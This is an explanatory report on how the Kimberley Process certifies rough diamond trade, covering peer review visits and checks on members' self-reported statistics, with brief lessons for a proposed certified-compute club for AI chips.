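# How the Kimberley Process monitors its members, and what a certified-compute club would need

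## What the Kimberley Process is and what its certificate promises

The Kimberley Process is an arrangement among governments to control the international trade in rough (unpolished) diamonds and to stop rebel armies from using them to pay for wars. Its members, known as Participants, agree to trade rough diamonds only with one another and to send a government certificate with every shipment that crosses a border. The scheme has run since 1 January 2003, and in December 2026 it had 60 Participants representing 86 countries, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026). The numbers differ because the European Union joins as a single Participant for its 27 states.

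The Kimberley Process began as a response to the wars of the 1990s in Angola, Sierra Leone and other African countries, where diamond sales paid for much of the fighting. According to *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (KP Civil Society Coalition, 2015), campaigners documented the trade, dealers began to fear a consumer boycott, and in May 2000 South Africa invited governments, companies and campaign groups to the town of Kimberley to look for a solution.

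The Kimberley Process is not based on a treaty. Its public question-and-answer page, *Find answers to the big challenges we face*, explains that it is neither an international organisation in the strict sense nor a legal agreement, and that each member applies the rules through its own national laws. The Council of the European Union reprinted the founding text, known as the core document, in *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002), alongside the rules that apply it in Europe. The core document's undertakings are phrased as things members "should" do, and they gain legal force when a government writes them into its own law.

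The scheme's record is also relevant to a newer idea, the certified-compute club. This would be a group of states that trade advanced AI chips or computing services only with members certified as following agreed rules. The club would have to decide when to trust what a member reports about itself, as the Kimberley Process has had to do for more than twenty years.

### One parcel, from Sierra Leone to Antwerp

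When a small-scale miner in Sierra Leone digs diamonds from a riverbed, hardly anyone sees them come out of the ground. Under licence rules that Mining Journal described, the miner had to sell to a licensed dealer or exporter and record the sale on a card, which the Director of Mines or an authorised officer could ask to see. The government told the other members in its *Sierra Leone Annual Report 2018* that it also keeps monitoring officers in the field who deal with miners directly. The evidence of where the diamonds came from is largely these cards and the officers' visits. If a dealer added a few stones from across the border and filled in a card for them, the people best placed to notice would probably miss them.

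The exporter then takes the parcel to the government's Precious Minerals Trading Directorate. A customs officer watches the valuation and is one of the certificate's signatories. After the exporter pays the duties, officials seal the parcel in front of the customs officer and a government mines monitor, and the government issues the certificate. Sierra Leone's National Minerals Agency assures exporters that nobody will open the parcel again at the airport.

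The certificate is a numbered, forgery-resistant sheet of paper. It gives the dates of issue and expiry, the issuing authority, the exporter and importer, the number of parcels, the weight in carats, the value in US dollars and the customs codes. It also bears a fixed statement that the diamonds have been "handled in accordance with the provisions of" the scheme. With this statement, the exporting government affirms that the shipment went through its controls, and the buyer has to infer that the diamonds did not fund a war. The certificate does not identify individual stones. The core document defines a parcel as diamonds that are "packed together and that are not individualised", and a description of their quality is optional.

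If the parcel changes planes in a third country, officials there need only make sure that it leaves unopened.

A diamond shipment entering Belgium from outside the European Union goes to the Diamond Office in Antwerp, the only customs office in the country that may clear it. The European regulation requires that another member's authority has validated the certificate, that the seals on the tamper-resistant container are unbroken, and that the certificate clearly identifies the consignment. An authority may open every container to compare the contents with the paperwork, or use a risk analysis to choose which ones to open, and Belgium checks them all. *Import and Export Procedures* (2026), from the Antwerp World Diamond Centre (AWDC), lists a compulsory check by the economy ministry for every shipment from outside the Union, and the centre's *Update on the G7 Sanctions* describes a physical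 inspection by the ministry's diamond experts. The centre is a trade body that promotes Antwerp, but the check is required by law.

If everything matches, the authority confirms the import on the original certificate within ten working days. If something doesn't match, the authority detains the shipment and informs the European Commission and the government named on the certificate within a month. It can still release the stones if the fault was unintentional and is corrected.

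These checks should catch broken seals, wrong weights and crude forgeries, since European officials hold specimens of each member's certificates, stamps and signatures. But an inspector in Antwerp who opens a parcel with a genuine certificate, an intact seal and the correct number of carats has no dependable way to tell whether the stones came from a licensed pit in Sierra Leone or a rebel-held one next door. By the Kimberley Process's own account, scientists have not agreed on a method for tracing an individual stone to its source, and the scheme relies on administrative controls from the mine onwards. Experts can sometimes tell that a whole batch looks unlike a country's usual production, which is useful evidence but far from proof of one parcel's origin.

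The stones become harder to trace after Antwerp. A dealer who re-exports them needs a new certificate from a European authority and must show that they entered lawfully. Members of an approved trade association may show this with a signed declaration. The core document requires a country of origin only for parcels from a single source, so if the dealer mixes the Sierra Leonean stones with others, the paperwork may no longer name Sierra Leone. The scheme stops covering the stones once a cutter polishes them.

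### What each government undertakes

The core document contains undertakings and a longer annex of recommendations, which governments are to take into account "where appropriate". This division affects what anyone can later call a violation.

| Subject | Undertaking | Recommendation only |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Set up controls designed to eliminate conflict diamonds from imports and exports; name an importing and an exporting authority; pass laws with dissuasive penalties | License mines, diggers, dealers and couriers; route cash purchases through banks |
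| Containers | Ship rough diamonds in tamper-resistant containers | Seal the certificate, or an authenticated copy, in with the stones |
| Certificates | Send a validated certificate with every export, demand one for every import, and confirm receipt to the exporting authority | Ask the exporter to declare that the stones are not conflict diamonds; open the parcel on arrival and compare it with the certificate |
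| Record keeping | Keep import certificates accessible for at least three years; collect and exchange production and trade figures | Make traders keep daily buying and selling records for five years |
| Non-members | Allow no imports from them and no exports to them | Nothing further |

Most of the measures that would protect the start of the chain, at the pit and in the dealer's office, are in the right-hand column. Members undertake to have a system "designed to" keep conflict diamonds out, and the preamble allows for different approaches in different countries. The negotiators left this room because a state can fence three large industrial mines but not the riverbeds where many thousands of people dig. The members later adopted further guidance on internal controls, and the KP Civil Society Coalition reads the standards as requiring a government to trace stones back to the mine or the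 point of import. Even so, two honest reviewers could disagree about whether a government with a weak licensing office was in breach.

The government that runs these controls also issues the certificate, and no outside body countersigns it. When Sierra Leone certifies a parcel, it vouches for its own monitors, customs officers and licensing records, and the importing country has agreed in advance to accept that. Self-certification is cheap, and it appeals to states that care about sovereignty because it puts no foreign inspector in their export offices. But a certificate is only as reliable as the government that issues it, and certificates matter most where governments have the least control over their diamond fields.

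The rule in the last row of the table gives the arrangement some force. Joining is voluntary, but the Participants include all the major producing, exporting and importing countries, so a producer that stays out or is expelled has almost nowhere to sell rough diamonds lawfully. The European regulation applies the rule to exports as well as imports, so an authority there may not certify an export unless the stones are really going to another member. The rule binds only trade through official channels, however. Diamonds are small, and a smuggler who gets them into a neighbouring member state may obtain that state's certificate.

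### Who takes the decisions

Governments, industry and campaign groups all take part in the Kimberley Process, which is unusual for a trade regime. Only governments make decisions, and the others attend as Observers. The main industry Observer is the World Diamond Council, which provides technical expertise and promotes a "system of warranties", under which sellers guarantee on each invoice that their diamonds are free of conflict, based on their own knowledge or a written guarantee from their supplier. Civil society groups work through the KP Civil Society Coalition, whose members join working groups, take part in periodic review visits and publish their own investigations. The Kimberley Process lists two further Observers, a development body concerned with small-scale miners and an association of African producer governments.

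One Participant chairs the scheme each calendar year, and the vice-chair normally takes over the next. India held the chair in 2026, with Ghana to follow in 2027 and Armenia in 2028. For most of the scheme's life, the chair also served as its secretariat. Botswana now hosts a separate secretariat, which has no inspectors of its own. Standing working groups handle monitoring, statistics and technical questions, and a committee advises the chair on admitting members and dealing with those that fail to comply.

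Major decisions go to the Plenary, the yearly meeting of all Participants and Observers, normally held in private. Under the core document, Participants are to reach decisions by consensus, and if that proves impossible, the chair is to conduct consultations. The document doesn't specify what happens if the consultations fail. According to Smillie's *Paddles for Kimberley* (2010), a draft of August 2001 offered a vote as a fallback, but the negotiators could not agree on a voting procedure and settled on this vaguer wording instead.

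The core document also left "consensus" undefined. The Kimberley Process' *Rules of Procedure of Meetings of the Plenary* (2003) defines it as the absence of a formal objection from any Participant present. Observers may speak and submit proposals, but their objections don't count. Absent governments can't block a decision either, and 51 of the 60 attended in 2026. Any government present can block a decision alone, and the 2003 rules make no exception for a government whose conduct is under discussion. Even in an emergency, a member that wants a special session between Plenaries needs the support of a third of the Participants, and a single objection within fourteen working days prevents it.

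### A narrow definition

These rules exist to keep out conflict diamonds, a narrower category than most people would guess. The core document defines them as "rough diamonds used by rebel movements or their allies to finance conflict" against legitimate governments, as described in United Nations Security Council resolutions. The definition covers only diamonds that fund a rebellion against a recognised government, so it excludes violence by a state's own soldiers, police or mine guards, as well as wars that a government itself wages with diamond revenue.

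Suppose a reviewer visits a diamond field and learns that soldiers have driven the diggers off by force and killed some of them. If the army then sells the stones through the official export office with proper records, the reviewer has found no conflict diamonds and quite possibly no breach of the scheme. Smuggling the stones over the border would be a breach, because it would mean the government's internal controls had failed. The reviewer can therefore report smuggling as non-compliance, but has to treat the killings as background or argue that they are a symptom of poor control. The core document allows a special review mission when there are credible signs of "significant non-compliance", but the KP Civil Society Coalition noted that, as of 2015, the members had never defined that threshold.

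The definition also limits what the scheme's successes show. The KP Civil Society Coalition put conflict diamonds at up to 15% of world production in the mid and late 1990s, and the Kimberley Process now puts them below 0.1%. The fall is probably real, since several of the rebel wars ended. But the figures count only diamonds that fund one kind of violence, so they don't show whether other diamond-funded violence has fallen.

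Changing the definition of conflict diamonds also requires consensus. The Plenary in New Delhi in early December 2026 again left it unchanged, as IDEX Online reported in *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*.

A government that has lost control of its diamond fields, or whose officials profit from smuggling, can therefore go on issuing genuine certificates that make false claims. The paper will be authentic and the seal intact, so the other members would need another way to find out that the claims were false, and a way to respond.

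## How members review one another

Throughout the negotiations, campaign groups argued unsuccessfully for independent inspectors to check every member at regular intervals. Smillie (2002) wrote in *The Kimberley Process*, a paper for the campaign group Partnership Africa Canada, that most of the governments that spoke on the subject rejected the idea outright. Many others kept quiet or said the time was not right.

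The governments' reasons were cost, commercial confidentiality and national sovereignty. Smillie thought the cost argument disingenuous and suggested a levy of 0.1 per cent on the value of each rough diamond shipment, expecting it to raise more than $79 million a year. That looks much too high. The same paper cites an estimate of $6.8 billion for the world's rough diamond production in 1999, so a levy charged once on each stone would have raised about $7 million. To raise $79 million, it would have to be charged on each stone eleven or twelve times. Still, $7 million a year would probably have paid for a small inspectorate, and De Beers, then the dominant diamond company, was spending several million a year to keep synthetic stones out of the trade.

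Some governments worried more than others about confidentiality. Smillie noted in 2010 that Russia treated its production figures as a state secret. On ordinary business secrets, he argued in 2002 that accountants audit companies all the time without publishing what they see. Reviewers would also have little need for a trader's books, because they would be testing a government's controls.

One head of delegation objected on grounds of sovereignty, saying that no international agreement had compulsory monitoring. The Chemical Weapons Convention came close, but Smillie's main reply was that membership of the diamond scheme was voluntary, so a government that agreed to issue certificates as a condition of joining could agree to regular inspection in the same way. He accepted that nobody could force a mission on a country that refused one, but he wanted refusal to have consequences, so the disagreement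 was over whether a member could turn inspectors away and keep its place in the trade.

Under the text that governments agreed on in Ottawa in March 2002, the Plenary could decide on extra checks, including review missions by other members, where there were "credible indications of significant non-compliance". The text did not provide for routine visits. The host had to consent to a mission and agree to its size, membership, terms of reference and timetable. Members were to keep compliance matters strictly confidential.

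Smillie used the United Arab Emirates, which have no diamond mines, to show how hard it would be to start a mission. Belgium's diamond imports from the Emirates had risen from $4.2 million in 1998 to $149.5 million in 2001, and United Nations investigators had mentioned the country in several reports. If the Emirates joined, the full Plenary would have to agree that these signs were serious enough for a mission, and the Emirates would then have to accept it and its terms.

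The US General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress, reviewed the agreement in June 2002 and also criticized it. In the passage that Smillie quotes, the office allowed for sovereignty and sensitive data but still found that the monitoring provisions "lack rigor". It warned that the scheme could give "the appearance of control" while conflict diamonds continued to enter the legal trade.

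### Voluntary peer review

The members added routine reviews in the scheme's first year, at their 2003 Plenary in Sun City, South Africa. According to *Kimberley Process Agrees to Peer Review*, a report in the jewellery trade publication JCK, the reasoning was that a country under suspicion would ask for a review to clear its name. Alex Yearsley of Global Witness, the British group that had exposed the role of diamonds in Angola's civil war, called the deal "a step in the right direction", though not everything the group had wanted.

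Most members agreed to be reviewed, although visits were voluntary. In a review of its first three years, the Kimberley Process (2006) recorded visits to 32 Participants between January 2004 and September 2006. Of the 45 Participants it counted, all but Croatia, Indonesia and Venezuela had received or invited a visit or a mission. The chair and the other members openly encouraged everyone to issue an invitation, so Participants were under more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests.

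Some visits led to changes. A few producing countries adopted a proper procedure for importing diamonds after reviewers pointed out that they lacked one. Another government opened an investigation into suspicious trading because of what a team found.

Brazil is a more mixed example. Partnership Africa Canada published a report on fraud in the country's diamond trade in 2005, the federal police investigated, and Brazil suspended its exports. A review team arrived in May 2006 and found the country in breach, with untrained customs staff and a flawed certificate. The Brazilian authorities were open with the team and invited a follow-up visit. The team confirmed and added detail to a problem that campaigners had already made public. That was useful, but it doesn't show that a review team would have uncovered the fraud on its own.

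Some review teams found faults that the host hadn't known about, but the Kimberley Process conceded that its teams lacked the time for "penetrating research" and would have missed some cases of weak or total non-compliance. Thailand, which had not yet hosted a visit, overstated the problem when it suggested that reviewers could detect serious problems only if the host reported them. The Kimberley Process also found that some teams checked thoroughly whether a country's mines could produce what it exported, while others didn't check at all.

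The Plenary revised the rules in Gaborone, Botswana, in November 2006. The three-year review had recommended keeping the system and focusing later visits on problems found during earlier ones. It also recommended that experts disclose conflicts of interest, and suggested allowing four years for the second round instead of three.

The next major revision came out of a reform cycle from 2017 to 2019. Fischler (2019), then president of the World Diamond Council, told members at the New Delhi Plenary that they needed a more stringent system and should enforce their own standards more consistently. The Plenary adopted a new decision on peer review, AD/Delhi/2019/002, which set the rules now in use. Campaigners scorned the whole reform package, and IPIS's *Conflict diamond certification scheme unable and unwilling to reform* (2019) dismissed the agreed changes as "insignificant". The 2019 decision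 tidied up the procedure, but the campaigners were largely right on the points that had divided the negotiators in 2002. Governments still review one another by consent and still keep the reports to themselves.

### A review from invitation to follow-up

Benson's *Digging Down into the Kimberley Process*, written for the industry's World Diamond Council, gives the fullest public account of the 2019 rules.

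Each member sends in an annual report on the previous year by 31 March. The Working Group on Monitoring reads these reports alongside the trade statistics and summarises its findings on each member for the Plenary. A government describing its own controls has little reason to dwell on the weak ones. In 2006 the Kimberley Process found that some members that hadn't yet hosted a visit said too little about their internal controls. In particular, they left out what evidence an exporter needed to get a certificate.

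A review visit lets outsiders compare such a report with what they see on the ground. Every member should receive a visit at least every five years, but it must request or agree to the visit. Members and Observers submit lists of experts for the review teams each year. A candidate must know the rules, have technical expertise and have worked on diamond controls in a producing or trading country. Under the original system, the scheme's chair assembled the teams from a roster, which had 97 names by July 2006.

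A team normally has about five people, drawn from governments, industry and civil society, and no member or Observer may send more than two. The leader should have been on earlier reviews and ideally speaks the host's language. The experts work for other members and for the Observers, so they usually understand diamond controls well, but their employers have to get along with the host after the visit. Under the rules, each expert is therefore asked to act as a professional rather than a delegate.

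The team leader prepares the visit, and an official of the host government, the "focal point", coordinates it locally. If the country has hosted a team before, the programme must cover the problems that team raised. The visit usually fits within a working week. In a producing country, the reviewers need to see mines as well as the export office and customs posts, and travel between them can take much of that time. The reviewers look at the government's system and do not audit companies, as Smillie explained in 2010. At that time, a typical review lasted about three days.

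Whether a few days are enough depends on the country. An export office in a trading centre can show a team most of what it does in that time. A team checking thousands of diggers along remote rivers can only sample them, and the host has much influence over which ones it meets. The team may end up seeing very little. Smillie describes a nine-member review team in Guinea that spent less than two hours outside the capital and took more than a year to finish its report.

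After the visit, the leader coordinates a draft report, which should reflect the whole team's opinion, and sends it to the scheme's chair and the host government. In 2006 the team had 30 days to write the draft, and the host had another 30 to comment. Showing the host a draft lets it correct the team's mistakes, but also lets it argue for softer wording before most other members have read the report. The leader then submits the final report to the chair of the Working Group on Monitoring.

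Follow-up relies mostly on the host government. Starting with the annual reports for 2005, the Working Group has asked governments to describe what they have done about a team's recommendations. In 2010, Smillie still found a "chronic lack of follow-up". Teams had repeatedly said that internal controls in Angola, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Sierra Leone were extremely weak, and he saw little progress after seven years. Some of this was due to a lack of money and staff rather than unwillingness. Guyana and Ghana were still waiting for technical help that the scheme had promised them.

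Review missions are for emergencies. If there are credible signs that a member is breaking the rules, the Working Group can recommend a mission, and the scheme's chair decides whether to send one. This is quicker than waiting for the yearly Plenary, which the 2002 text would have required. But a mission still needs the host government's consent, without which the faster decision doesn't help. Missions were rare in the early years. By September 2006, teams had carried out two to member countries, compared with 32 ordinary visits. In practice, missions and ordinary visits can overlap, because a routine visit to a country under suspicion becomes partly an investigation.

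### Who pays, and who does the office work

Whoever sends an expert on a review visit has generally had to fund it. Partnership Africa Canada, a campaign group, paid for experts from six African producer countries to take part in 16 visits. The Kimberley Process valued these experts because officials who deal with small-scale diggers at home know what to look for elsewhere. But it warned that civil society could not go on paying for everyone. According to Smillie, some campaign groups were paying a larger share of review costs than most governments, and some members had never taken part in a review. Rio Tinto Diamonds, Norway, Switzerland and the United States later contributed to a fund for campaigners' participation.

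In 2019 the members agreed that a broader fund with several donors would be useful, but put off creating it. In *A work in progress*, Benson (2022) took this to mean that they would wait until the scheme had a permanent secretariat.

The Kimberley Process was slow to set up a permanent secretariat. From 2013, World Diamond Council members funded and ran an office that helped the chair with administration, according to the council's *KP Reform Takes Center Stage* (2019). The industry was therefore paying for part of the administration of the scheme that regulated it. In November 2022, Kimberley Process members confirmed Botswana as the host of a permanent secretariat, which was to begin work in 2024.

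By May 2026 the new office was short of money. Delegates at the members' mid-year meeting in Mumbai faced what GJEPC's *What We Saw this Week was the Kimberley Process at its Best* called a "serious funding challenge". Ronnie VanderLinden, president of the World Diamond Council, praised governments, industry and campaigners for finding a solution together. In December the Plenary approved a funding mechanism for 2027 to 2029 and a budget for 2027, according to Webindia123's *Kimberley Process adopts four key decisions to strengthen global diamond trade governance* (2026).

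That should keep the office open. Smillie had wanted a small secretariat to manage reviews and follow up on their recommendations, a job that in 2010 fell to whichever government chaired the Working Group. The office needed a rescue in its third year, so it is not yet in a strong position to press members to act on recommendations.

### How often the visits happen

The Working Group on Monitoring finalised six review visit reports in 2026, and members submitted 54 annual reports for 2025, according to figures from India's Commerce Ministry that IANS published. About nine in ten of the 60 Participants had therefore described their own controls.

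The visits are much further behind. Visiting sixty Participants every five years requires twelve visits a year. At six a year, visiting each one once would take ten years.

This is only a rough guide, because some of the six reports may describe visits from 2025 or earlier, and teams may have made visits in 2026 that they haven't yet written up. A single year may also be unrepresentative. But the gap is large, and the early record suggests that the faster pace is feasible. Between January 2004 and September 2006, teams visited 32 Participants in 33 months, or nearly twelve a year, when the scheme was new and had fewer members to draw experts from. Twelve visits with five people each would take sixty expert places a year, about one per Participant.

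The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, which sits in the same meetings, describes a similar shortfall. In its closing speech to the Dubai Plenary in November 2025, *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process*, coordinator Jaff Bamenjo said that some countries had not requested a visit or had gone 10 to 15 years without one, and that others had sent in no annual report. The speech doesn't name the countries, so outsiders can't check the claim country by country, but gaps that long are to be expected if teams make about six visits a year and go only where a government invites them. The five-year limit evidently hasn't made reluctant governments request visits.

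Bamenjo also said that too many visits had become "tick-box" exercises that ignored corruption, environmental damage and the insecurity behind much illegal trading. Part of this complaint is about the scheme's rules, since reviewers can hardly find a government in breach of an environmental standard that the members never adopted. Insecurity is closer to the reviewers' job, because a government that can't police its diamond fields will struggle to stop smuggling. A team that only checks whether the right forms exist could easily miss that insecurity.

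### Behind closed doors

Every member and Observer can read finished review reports on a restricted part of the scheme's website, but the public sees much less. In 2006 the rules called for public summaries and the Kimberley Process urged members to post them consistently, but in 2010 Smillie found them only "in some cases". The Working Group has not become more open about its own meetings either. The most recent summary on the Kimberley Process' *Working Group on Monitoring (WGM)* page is of a teleconference in March 2013.

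In the World Diamond Council's defence of this secrecy, Benson argues that members speak frankly because they do so in private. He says that besides exposing breaches, reviews help governments improve their controls, which is why many welcome a visit. In most of the difficult cases, he writes, programmes based on the reviewers' advice eased the problem, and the host government usually cooperated because losing access to the legal trade would have been worse.

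This is plausible for a government that wants to do better. An official who knows that the export office keeps poor records will probably tell a visiting colleague more if the remark won't appear in a newspaper, and some members told the 2006 review that confidentiality had been crucial to their cooperation. But outsiders cannot test Benson's claim about the difficult cases, because the evidence is in reports they are not allowed to read. Smillie also pointed out that governments had once resisted publishing their trade statistics on much the same grounds, and that publishing more of them did no apparent harm.

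Keeping a review report secret matters most when the host has no wish to improve. The governments that would decide whether to exclude the host can read the report, but diamond buyers, journalists and voters can't, so they can't ask a government why it read a damning report and did nothing. Publication wouldn't force anyone to act, but it would make inaction more awkward.

Benson notes that a team's recommendations almost never become public unless they appear in the communiqué, the joint statement that members adopt at the end of a Plenary. By May 2026, members had failed to adopt a communiqué for three years in a row, according to the Coalition's complaint in Jeffay's *KP Must Meet Minimum Expectations, says Civil Society* (2026). The New Delhi Plenary that December also ended without one, IDEX Online reported. India's chair, Yashvir Singh, instead issued a Chair's Statement in his name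 alone, so no other government had to endorse any comments in it about a member's compliance.

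## How self-reported statistics are checked

A review team can visit only by invitation, and the public rarely sees its report. Trade statistics are more open, because every member has to submit them and anyone can look up the annual totals online. If two governments report different amounts for the same trade, or a country exports more diamonds than it seems to have, other members can ask why without visiting first. But the governments that issue the certificates also supply the figures, so the checks work best when someone compares them with a second source.

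### What members report

Annex III of the core document requires members to report statistics. Benson explains in *Revealing the dark side of the moon* that each member submits its imports and exports every quarter, by weight and value. It also reports how many certificates it issued for exports and how many arrived with imports. Producing countries report twice a year how many carats they mined and what the stones were worth. The trade figures follow the international customs codes, which distinguish industrial diamonds from gem-quality ones.

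A Working Group on Statistics compiles the figures. Canada chaired it first, and the US Census Bureau took over in January 2009, with the US Geological Survey helping to review submissions. Benson wrote that members hoped to hand the job to the Botswana secretariat about three years after the secretariat opened, when it was due to have a staff of four.

Members verify their own figures. Under the procedure in the Kimberley Process's 2006 review, the Working Group published preliminary tables for members within a week of each deadline. Each government then checked its entries, discussed apparent discrepancies with its trading partners and made corrections. This is an easy way to catch typing errors. It also lets two governments settle on a common figure before outsiders see that they disagreed, and the published tables won't show whether that figure is correct.

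According to the campaign newsletter *Other Facets Number 19*, reporting in 2003 was so bad that the database was "virtually useless", although it still showed large discrepancies between some trading partners. The 2004 figures were much better, but the Working Group did not complete a comprehensive analysis until May 2006. Some members wanted to pay an outside body to do this work. Others thought the scheme should save its limited money for countries where conflict diamonds were a clear risk, and the members reached no agreement.

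The figures could not be complete until Russia, which now mines almost a third of the world's diamonds by weight, stopped keeping its production secret. Smillie dates the change to 2004, when Russia agreed to submit quarterly trade figures and half-yearly production figures. Benson dates the declassification to laws that Russia passed before the scheme began in January 2003. Both may be right if Russia changed the law first and agreed to regular reporting later.

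For several years only members could see the database. In 2006 members were still discussing what to publish, and Smillie wrote in 2010 that most of the increase in openness had come in the previous two years. The *Public Statistics Area* now has figures going back to 2004. The Working Group adds each year's data about six months after the year ends and may revise older figures at the same time. An outsider who relies on these tables may therefore not learn of a suspicious January shipment until about 18 months later.

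Kimberley Process members reported mining 98.8 million carats worth $9.2 billion in 2025, the latest full year, and exporting 264.1 million carats worth $25.3 billion (*Annual Global Summary*, 2026). Exports are much larger because the total counts a stone again each time it crosses a border between members.

### Comparing exports with imports

A mirror comparison checks one country's recorded exports against its partner's recorded imports. Partnership Africa Canada's *Diamonds and Human Security Annual Review 2009* (2009) gives an example. If South Africa reports exporting 1,000 carats worth $100,000 to Mauritius, Mauritius should report importing the same quantity at the same value. If it doesn't, someone should ask both governments why.

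In 2002, Smillie applied this test to trade from before the scheme existed. He compared the official diamond exports of five West African countries from 1994 to 1999 with the imports Belgium recorded from them. The gap was widest in 1996.

| Country, 1996 | Official exports ($ million) | Belgian imports from there ($ million) | Excess ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | None known | 616.2 | 616.2 |
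| Côte d'Ivoire | 2.4 | 204.2 | 201.8 |
| Gambia | 0 | 128.1 | 128.1 |
| Sierra Leone | 27.6 | 93.4 | 65.8 |
| Guinea | 35.5 | 83.6 | 48.1 |
| Total | 65.5 | 1,125.5 | 1,060.0 |

The five countries' official exports account for only about 6% of the diamond imports Belgium recorded from them. None of the five officially imported diamonds, so they can't have been lawfully passing on another country's stones. Gambia has no diamonds. Liberia was at war and had never mined many, and Smillie thought it unlikely that most of the "Liberian" stones had ever entered the country. He concluded that importers named Liberia to hide where the stones came from. Part of the excess from Sierra Leone and Guinea could have been mined there and smuggled out.

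Over the six years, the excess averaged about $663 million a year, or roughly a tenth of world production. This figure is rough, partly because Belgium was not the only buyer. In 1995, Belgium recorded $6.7 million less from Sierra Leone than that country had exported, and $8.5 million less from Guinea. Sales to other countries would explain these shortfalls without any fraud. If some official exports went elsewhere in the other years too, the true excess was larger than the table shows. Smillie also warned against adding these figures to estimates for other regions, because smuggled Angolan stones may have passed through West Africa and would then be counted twice. But no such adjustment comes close to explaining the $616 million from Liberia.

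The test worked well because the two sets of figures came from different sources. African governments counted what went through their export offices, while Belgian officials recorded what importers told them. The Plenary later required members to take their trade figures from Kimberley certificates, which makes the figures easier to compare. It also removes some innocent discrepancies, because members are supposed to date a shipment by the day its certificate was issued. A parcel that leaves in December and arrives in January should therefore appear in the same quarter in both sets.

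Both governments now copy their figures from the same certificate, so if it contains a false figure and the importer accepts it, their records will still match. A register of AI chips would have the same weakness if buyer and seller both filled it in from one shipping document. An importing authority that weighs and values the stones itself, as Belgium's does, provides some independent evidence. Experts can disagree in good faith about a parcel's value, however, so a small difference in dollars is less suspicious than a difference in carats.

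In 2025, world exports and imports differed by about 471,000 carats, or 0.2%, and recorded imports were worth 1.3% more than recorded exports. World totals can match this closely even when individual countries' figures are wrong, because an excess in one country can cancel out a shortfall in another. Guinea exported slightly less than 471,000 carats in all of 2006, so a 0.2% gap in world trade could hide a small producer's entire output. The annual public tables give each country's totals without its trading partners, so outsiders can't use them to check trade between particular pairs of countries.

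Customs records collected for other purposes allow a more independent check. For its October 2007 report *Loopholes in the Kimberley Process*, Global Witness searched the United Nations trade database, which relies mainly on customs departments. It found $10.2 million of rough diamond trade between members and non-members from 2004 to 2006. The scheme's own statistics could not have shown this trade, because they cover only shipments between members. Trade with the Republic of Congo accounted for $8.3 million of it, all after the scheme had removed that country.

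Some of the trade was probably recorded by mistake. A clerk who enters "MX" for a parcel of mixed origin records it as Mexican, and it is easy to confuse the Republic of Congo with the much larger neighboring Democratic Republic of the Congo. The sum is also tiny compared with the $35 billion of rough diamond imports that members reported for 2006. But fifteen members sent the United Nations no diamond figures, and smuggled diamonds don't usually appear in customs records, so Global Witness reasonably treated its total as a minimum. It asked the Kimberley Process to run the same comparison regularly.

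### Counting certificates

Importing authorities confirm each shipment's arrival, so every certificate should have a matching confirmation. If a government issued 500 certificates for exports to one country and that country reports receiving 480, then 20 parcels may have gone missing, or the importing authority may have failed to confirm them. If the country reports receiving more than 500, it may have accepted forgeries.

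Members reported issuing 30,583 certificates in 2025 and receiving 30,469, a difference of 114. They issue about 84 a day, so parcels in transit at the end of the year could explain the whole difference. But as with carats, errors in opposite directions cancel out in the total.

The certificate count can also reveal inconsistencies within a single country's figures. The Kimberley Process' *Guinea* page lists imports of 478 carats worth $405,000 for 2020, but no import certificates. Either Guinea let in diamonds without the required paperwork or an official left the certificate field blank. The second seems more likely, but confirming it would require access to the shipping records.

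Matching individual certificates would be much more informative than comparing yearly counts. Members considered a website where authorities could exchange details of each shipment, but the Kimberley Process judged it impossible in 2006 because some governments lacked the equipment, traders' data needed protection, and nobody had found the money. The lack of equipment must be less of an obstacle twenty years later. The Working Group's chair has since surveyed how members reconcile certificates with their partners, to draw up a guide to best practice.

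### Checking exports against supply

A country can export only diamonds that it has mined, imported or kept from earlier years, and it can't export the ones its own factories have already cut. This gives a simple limit:

exports ≤ production + imports + stocks drawn down − domestic use

Angola's figures show how much these checks depend on stocks. In the Kimberley Process' *Annual Global Summary* for 2023, Angola reported mining 9.75 million carats, importing none and exporting 10.02 million, so at least 260,000 carats must have come from stocks. The Kimberley Process table for 2024 shows that Angola mined 14.03 million carats and exported only 10.15 million, leaving 3.88 million in the country. In 2025 it exported 1.86 million carats more than it mined, which the stones left over from 2024 would more than cover.

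The Angolan figures are consistent over the three years, even though exports exceeded production in two of them. The published tables have no column for stocks, so an outsider has to work out what a government could have held. A government can therefore explain away an excess by claiming that it had old stones in a vault. Reviewers could check such a claim by asking to see the vault's records.

Domestic use is just as hard to verify. In 2024, Armenia, which mines no diamonds, imported 9.38 million carats worth $2.07 billion and exported 4.03 million carats worth $257 million. The difference was about 5.35 million carats and $1.8 billion. Armenian cutters may have polished these diamonds, which would lawfully remove them from the scheme's statistics, or dealers may still have been holding them at the end of the year. The figures would be the same if someone had smuggled them out.

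The limit also assumes that the production figure is true. Guyana requires miners to record their finds on weekly sheets, and exporters must have a sheet, countersigned in the field, for every stone in a parcel. Partnership Africa Canada examined the export files and found that smugglers evaded these strict rules by mixing a few inflated sheets with ordinary ones. In February 2009, one company exported 988 carats, worth $222,000, using sheets that recorded an implausible find of 409 carats in a week. Once the authorities accept such a sheet, stones from another country count as Guyanese production. Exports and supply then balance, and the importing country's records match too.

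### Prices and sudden jumps

Price per carat can expose a problem even when the weights agree. Diamonds vary so much in quality that a high or low average means little by itself, but a sudden fall may signal a problem, because a country's mines don't usually start producing much poorer stones overnight. The gap between a trading country's import and export prices also deserves attention. The United Arab Emirates imported diamonds at an average of $78 a carat in 2025 and exported them at $104, about a third more.

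Dealers there may have sorted mixed parcels and sold them at a profit, or sold more valuable stones from stock. They may also have bought stones that exporters had deliberately undervalued, for instance to pay less tax in the producing country. Undervaluation is hard to catch with a mirror comparison because the importer has little reason to object to a low price on the certificate. National averages can't distinguish between these explanations, so an analyst would need valuations of the same parcel at export and at import.

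### Guinea and Lebanon

Guinea's exports changed abruptly in 2007. These are the figures that Partnership Africa Canada took from the Kimberley Process:

| Year | Guinea's exports (carats) | Value ($ million) | Price per carat ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 692,995 | 47.2 | 68.12 |
| 2005 | 523,774 | 55.8 | 106.48 |
| 2006 | 468,122 | 42.9 | 91.68 |
| 2007 | 1,009,732 | 50.2 | 49.71 |
| 2008 | 3,097,360 | 66.7 | 21.54 |

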